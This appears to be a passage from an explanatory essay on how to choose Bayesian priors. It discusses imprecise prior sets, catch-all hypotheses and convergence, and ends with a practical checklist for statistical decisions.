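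Walley's method also deals with Carnap's problem of how to divide up the colours in an urn. Suppose one of six marbles drawn from an urn is red. Laplace's method gives the next marble a 1/4 chance of being red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", and 2/9 if they are red, blue and green. Walley's method with an *s* of 2 gives a range of 1/8 to 3/8 in both cases.

The objection is that *s* is a substantive assumption. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) explains that statisticians call such sets "near-ignorance" models because the user still has to supply a parameter. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) points out that the set also doesn't represent ignorance about everything. When *s* is 2, every prior in the set gives a probability of at most 1/3 that the first two tosses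 of a coin will differ, though the probability for a fair coin is 1/2. Someone who knew nothing about the coin would have no reason to set that limit.

Events that haven't happened yet cause particular trouble. After 50 trials without one, an *s* of 2 already puts the top of the range as low as 3.8%. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which is about several components failing from the same cause, concludes that updating with an *s* of 2 is too fast when a count is zero. It favours a range of values for *s* and limits on the expected frequencies. Experts have to provide those limits, so the problem of finding an informed prior remains.

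In 2002, Walley proposed a different set of priors. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) describes this set as achieving almost every desirable statistical property at once. Each prior in it is a mixture of one fixed prior and a small share of any other prior. If the fixed prior is flat and makes up 90% of the mixture, then after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, updating any prior in the set gives a credence of at least 98% that the coin's bias is between 0.55 and 0.65. But someone still has to choose the fixed prior and its share.

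Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes rules for the set of priors as a whole to prevent inertia, and Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of sets doesn't have this problem. Vallinder seems right that any set that allows learning goes beyond the evidence to some extent, so using a set reduces the arbitrariness of a single prior without eliminating it.

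A set of priors can also fail to settle a decision. If the probability that the next trial succeeds ranges from 0.50 to 0.67 across the set, paying 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on success is a good bet under every prior, but paying 60 cents is good under some and bad under others. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) defends indeterminate beliefs of this kind and acknowledges that they could leave people clueless about how their actions affect the distant future.

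### Starting with a few hypotheses and adding more

A wide prior spreads credence over many hypotheses that nobody takes seriously. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists divide their credence among the hypotheses someone has seriously put forward, plus a "catch-all" for everything else. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, scientists give it some of the catch-all's credence.

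Wenmackers and Romeijn turned this into a formal method. In their example, an inspector tests five dishes and all five test positive for infection. The odds in favour of carelessness rise by a factor of 20⁵, or 3.2 million. Yet this result would be surprising even in a careless kitchen, where its probability is about one in 3,000. So the inspector considers a third possibility, that the test strips were contaminated and would have turned positive on any dish.

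Suppose the inspector decides that contaminated strips deserved a prior of one in 1,000 all along, and that the other two hypotheses should have split the rest equally. After the five results, the odds of contamination over carelessness are then about 6 to 1. The odds between the two original hypotheses are still 3.2 million to 1, because adding a hypothesis doesn't change the ratios among the old ones. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage recommended this policy of reassigning credences as if the new hypothesis had been there from the start.

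Updating requires a probability for the data under the catch-all, and Gelman and Shalizi objected that nobody knows what it should be. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose two responses. In their "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood stay in the equations as symbols without values. In the "silent" version, every credence is conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses proposed so far. Either way, the inspector can compare the explicit hypotheses with one another but can't say how probable any of them is outright.

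#### How new hypotheses can prevent convergence

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) prove in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that open-minded Bayesian methods lose the usual guarantee of convergence. Even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis, an endless supply of false ones can keep the learner's predictions from converging to the right probabilities.

Suppose a coin is fair and the hypothesis "fair" has a prior of one half. The other half is reserved for hypotheses proposed later, each of which gets half of what remains. After every ten tosses, someone proposes a new hypothesis, which says that the tosses so far were certain to come out exactly as they did, that the next toss has a 90% chance of landing heads, and that all later tosses are fair. This hypothesis fits the past perfectly, while the last ten tosses have reduced the likelihood of every older hypothesis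 by a factor of several hundred or more. Each new hypothesis therefore starts with a credence above 99%, even though its prior is half that of the one before. As a result, the forecast for the toss after each proposal is about 90% heads when it should be 50%, and this never improves.

The guarantee still holds if the number of new hypotheses is finite. Otherwise, Sterkenburg and de Heide restore it with two rules. The total prior available for new hypotheses must be limited, and each new hypothesis must be scored on past data as if its forecasts had been the same as the learner's. A new hypothesis then gains no probability from fitting results that its author had already seen, and its initial posterior equals its prior. In the coin example, the tenth new hypothesis would start at about one in 2,000 and hardly affect the forecast. With these rules, once someone has proposed the true hypothesis,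 the learner's predictions of the next outcome converge with probability one. Sterkenburg and de Heide think the same holds for predictions about the whole future but haven't proved it.

When evidence is sparse, the repair may discard all the evidence there is. The inspector would have to leave the probability of contaminated strips at one in 1,000 despite the five results, and would need five more infected dishes to bring the odds to about 3 to 1 in favour of contamination. That seems too strict. The false hypotheses about the coin did so well because their priors were much too high. Ten tosses have about a thousand possible sequences, so a hypothesis that picks one after the fact should get only a tiny share of the credence. But contaminated strips are a common enough problem that the inspector could have listed them beforehand.

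It is reasonable to count old evidence for a new hypothesis only if someone could have given the hypothesis much the same prior without seeing the data. If that is in doubt, new evidence is safer. Here the inspector could touch an unused strip to something sterile, which would settle the matter with far less work than five more dishes.

### Choosing a prior by how its posteriors behave

Lin's advice for choosing a prior is "Think ahead, work backward." We can often say how a sensible person's credences should respond to evidence, and conditionalization then limits which priors they could have started with. Most other advice about priors concerns what someone should believe before the evidence arrives.

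One example is Shimony's requirement that, for each hypothesis under serious consideration, some possible evidence could make it more probable than not. This rules out the infinitesimal credence in "all ravens are black" described earlier. A stronger requirement is that credences converge to the truth. Most Bayesians treat convergence as a welcome consequence of good priors, whereas Lin treats it as a basic requirement that can justify a choice of prior.

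Suppose we want to learn an unknown curve from noisy measurements, using step functions with 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on without limit. Lin cites a theorem that Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1998. For a prior that covers each of these models fully, the posterior is guaranteed to approach the true curve, whatever it is, only if the prior probability of the model with 2^*k* steps falls faster than 1/*k*! as *k* grows. Halving the probability at each stage isn't enough. Lin sees this as a justification for Ockham's razor that neither of the traditional schools can give. Subjective Bayesians only require credences to be coherent, and objective Bayesians want them to be as even as possible, which here would favour complicated curves.

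Some Bayesians would object that a person who already has a prior can't replace it without new evidence, because that would violate conditionalization. Lin replies that this objection would also rule out nearly every other constraint on priors. People also don't begin an inquiry with a credence in every relevant claim, and a requirement on posteriors can guide them as they form the missing credences.

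The more serious objection is that we never reach the long run, so what would happen there seems irrelevant to what we should believe now. Lin compares the long run to the thought experiments philosophers often use, such as the brain in a vat, which nobody dismisses for being unrealistic. If someone should be confident that all ravens are black after seeing an enormous number of black ones, that is a fact about good reasoning, and conditionalization connects it to what they should believe when they have little data.

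This answers the charge of irrelevance, but it gives little guidance to someone who has seen only 20 ravens. Suppose two people divide their remaining credence as in the earlier example, so that it halves with each further black raven. One starts with a credence of one half that all ravens are black, and the other starts at 10⁻³⁰. Both will converge to the truth. After 20 black ravens, the first person's odds are about a million to one in favour, and the second's are about 10²⁴ to one against. The second needs 100 black ravens to reach even odds. Requiring convergence rules out priors that would never lead to the truth, but it doesn't limit how many observations a prior can require.

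The same method works better with a realistic amount of data. Before collecting any, you can imagine a few results that might occur, write down what you would want to conclude from each, and work out which priors would give those conclusions. If someone wanted to be 90% sure after 20 black ravens, with the remaining credence divided as above, they would need a prior of about one in 117,000. Anyone who finds that absurdly low has learned that the rest of their prior gives too much probability to nonblack ravens turning up early. Judgments about imaginary data are no more certain than other judgments, but they are often easier to make than direct judgments about the prior.

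### Which option to use

1. Work out the prior at which the decision would change. If every prior you could defend is on the same side of it, act, and report the break-even point.
2. If not, look for a test that could change the decision, and compare tests by their average log likelihood ratio per dollar or per day. Run the best one if you can afford it.
3. If you have a good record of similar cases, use an informed prior. Name the reference class and give the answer for the next best one.
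4. If there is no such record, or if the people who will use the result start from different priors, report a range from a set of priors. State how much weight the priors have and why, and try a larger weight if the event has never happened.
5. If you doubt that the truth is on your list, hold some credence in reserve for new hypotheses. Test any that someone devised to fit the old data on new data.
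6. If the model has many unknowns, simulate the amount of data you expect to have and choose a prior whose posteriors behave sensibly. Check for convergence as well if you will use the model for a long time.
7. If reasonable priors still disagree about what to do, say so, and prefer an action that you can reverse if later evidence goes against it.
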